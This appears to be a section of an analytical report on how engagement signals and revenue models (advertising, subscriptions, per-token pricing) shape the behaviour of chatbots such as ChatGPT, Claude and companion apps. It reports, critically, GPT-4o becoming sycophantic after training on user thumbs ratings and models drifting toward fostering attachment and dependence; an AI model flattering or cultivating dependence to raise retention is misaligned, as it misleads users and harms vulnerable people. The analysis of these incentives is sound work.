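Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. He told employees to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, in particular through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues say these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations of answers. They report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from the higher engagement.

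This is better evidence than employees' recollections because the *Wall Street Journal* obtained the memo itself. It shows that seven months after OpenAI withdrew HH, its chief executive wanted to make more use of the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It doesn't show how engineers carried out the instruction, and they could have made users' votes a larger part of the training reward or only used them to find faults to fix. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* lists other aims in the memo, including faster and more reliable answers and more personalization.

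OpenAI's later statements are similarly vague. The *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 update, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The company notes that benchmarks don't always reveal problems in these areas, which is a good reason to listen to users. But "feedback" could mean that OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward, or that staff read complaints and rewrote some training examples. Reading complaints carries much less risk, because training then doesn't reward the model for whatever answers earn approval.

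OpenAI has cited both user feedback and usage in deciding whether to keep GPT-4o available. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back after some paying users said they preferred its style and warmth and needed more time to adapt their work. It retired the model on February 13, 2026. According to TechRadar, OpenAI felt that newer models had addressed most of those users' concerns and pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Neither the feedback nor the usage figure shows whether the people who still used GPT-4o were better off with it.

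OpenAI continued to treat growth as a sign of success. In early 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI missed internal targets for weekly active users and revenue* (2026) says the company missed an internal goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, though this is weaker evidence because it comes from a newsletter. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, and described this as deepening use. The wider range of tasks is more encouraging than the more frequent use, since a person who depends on a chatbot for comfort might use it more often without finding new uses for it.

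### Anthropic, Google and the makers of coding tools

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants the model to behave, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because they add value to our lives, not out of compulsion. By this standard, return visits are a good sign when users come back for that value, but a return rate doesn't show why they came back. The constitution states an intention and doesn't explain how much users' ratings or return rates count when Anthropic trains or releases a model.

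Anthropic also reported in early 2026 that the number of free Claude users had grown by 60% since January and the number of paying subscribers had doubled, according to *ChatGPT chạm mốc 900 triệu người dùng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

The public evidence for Google is mostly about reach. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in the third quarter of 2025, up from 450 million in July. A monthly count is an easy standard because it includes people who open the app only once a month. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika as opaque.

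Makers of coding tools can check whether code runs, but they also publicize measures of use. GitHub's researchers studied the share of suggestions that programmers accept, and Altman told employees that Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had grown by about 50% in a week. These figures may well reflect good code, but in METR's first trial, most programmers kept using a tool that had slowed them down.

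The table shows where each signal enters the work of the three developers with the most evidence.

| Developer | What shapes the answers | What informs a launch | Company goal | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (AI characters) | Annotators' rankings; predicted thumbs and continuation help select training examples | Engagement breadth and depth over seven days | Engagement | Published method |
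| Chai, 2023 | Predicted continuation and retries select one of four answers | Conversation length, then 30-day retention | Engagement, in order to raise retention | Published method |
| OpenAI | Thumbs reward in April 2025; head-to-head votes | Ratings, votes and usage; daily return rate | Task completion and return visits; 5% more daily users | Company statements for the thumbs reward, launch ratings and August goals; press reports for votes in training, return rates and the 5% target |

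None of the three is known to use retention directly as a training reward. When a company uses it later to compare finished models or set goals, models can still drift toward whatever brings people back.

### How advertising changes the incentive

How a company earns money affects which signals it can ignore. Olson (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024. OpenAI postponed advertising in the code red memo, but by January 2026 it was ready to announce ad tests for users of free ChatGPT and Go, its $8 subscription.

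In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads won't influence answers and says it does not optimize for time spent. The system's design partly supports the promise about ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes replies, so a failure in the ad service doesn't delay the answer. A language model interprets the conversation and suggests ads that might be relevant.

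Separation protects a particular answer from a particular advertiser. It doesn't remove the incentive to have more conversations, because revenue from ads is roughly

users × conversations per user × ads per conversation × price per ad

A model that brings people back more often increases the second factor even if ads don't affect its answers. OpenAI's promise about time spent doesn't cover return visits, which the company openly monitors. In its initial tests, OpenAI excluded ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This weakens the incentive where it could do the most harm, because a long conversation with someone in despair would earn nothing directly. But a person who returns every evening for comfort may also ask about other topics, such as hotels, where ads could appear.

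Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetization, ranks user trust first, user value second and advertiser value third, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He argues that the company needs ads to serve the many people who will never pay. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* notes that Facebook and Google made similar promises, and says the real test will come if OpenAI struggles to reach its target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue.

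The pressure is probably modest so far, because ads made up only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue. They were bringing in $1 billion a year at the end of August 2026, and Sacra, an investment research firm, put OpenAI's total revenue at $40 billion a year in July. Income Magazine's *Sam Altman anunţă creşterea ChatGPT*, a Romanian article that relays CNBC, reports that OpenAI expects ads to provide less than half of its future revenue, which still leaves room for a very large increase.

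### Payment by use

Businesses that build software around a model usually pay its developer by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The developer then earns more when the model writes longer answers or takes more steps to finish a task, which could reward wordiness.

Business customers are better placed than most users to notice, because they see the bill and can run two models on the same thousand insurance claims to compare errors and cost. Some seem to switch. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen to 27%, compared with 40% for Anthropic. OpenAI disputes the figures and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

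If Sacra is right that businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI has a strong financial reason to care whether its models complete tasks successfully. That reason applies mainly to work that customers can check. For example, a business that uses a model to process invoices will not notice if the same model gives people flattering advice about their marriages.

| Revenue model | The developer earns more when | Signal this favors | What it can reward by mistake |
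|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Fewer people cancel | Retention of paying users | Attachment; forgotten subscriptions |
| Advertising | People return and see more ads | Daily users and conversations | Habit and dependence |
| Payment by use | Customers buy more tokens | Volume of use | Long answers and unnecessary steps |

### Do subscriptions align the company with its users?

OpenAI claims that its goals match those of its users because people whom ChatGPT really helps will decide to subscribe "for the long haul". There is a sound argument behind this. A subscriber pays the same for 30 messages as for 3,000, and every message costs the company computing power. It therefore has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. If a subscriber has the same chance of cancelling each month, the expected profit from that person is:

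(monthly price − cost per message × messages per month) ÷ monthly chance of cancelling

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, each message costs the developer two cents, and the average subscriber sends 300 messages a month and has a 5% chance of cancelling each month. The developer makes $14 a month from each subscriber for an average of 20 months, or $280. If a new model raises use to 350 messages a month without affecting cancellations, that profit falls to $260.

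Suppose the new model is also warmer, and the monthly chance of cancelling falls to 4%. Monthly profit is still $13, but people stay for 25 months on average, so each subscriber brings in $325 in profit. The developer gains even though each extra message costs it money, and it gains the same amount whether people stay because the advice improved or because they have become attached. A subscription removes the reward for time spent but strengthens the reward for retention, so OpenAI's claim holds only to the extent that retention measures benefit.

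Payments to Replika, an app for creating AI companions, may not have shown whether users benefited from it. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI when Replika used its models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. People in that position will pay if they can, whether the companion is helping them or keeping them from other help.

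The people who persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o were also subscribers, so OpenAI could have had a commercial reason to respond to their complaints whether or not the model's warmth was good for them. OpenAI later retired the model, which counts against the idea that it will always keep whatever paying customers are attached to. But retiring it put little money at risk. The Decoder gives 800 million weekly users for January 2026, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people, far more than the 100,000 that Fortune reported. If all 800,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year, about 1% of Sacra's estimate of its annualized revenue for 2025.

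People can also keep paying for a subscription they don't use. Someone who forgets to cancel costs nothing to serve, so they are at least as profitable as a satisfied customer. A user who subscribed to find a job may cancel as soon as they find one.

Even if the argument were fully correct, it would apply only to a small minority of users. Báo Hà Tĩnh gives OpenAI's figures from early 2026 as 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million paying consumers, or about one in 18. The company earns money from the rest only if they start paying or see ads. It has not published evidence that the people who get real help are the ones who start paying, though it could reasonably hope so.

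OpenAI could test the claim with records from its many A/B tests. For each test, it could check whether the version that completed more tasks also had fewer cancellations months later, much as Google's researchers compared early metrics with long-run use. Subscriptions would be a good guide to the model's usefulness if cancellations fell mostly when it completed more tasks. If they fell just as much when the model only became warmer, OpenAI would be earning money from users' attachment to it.
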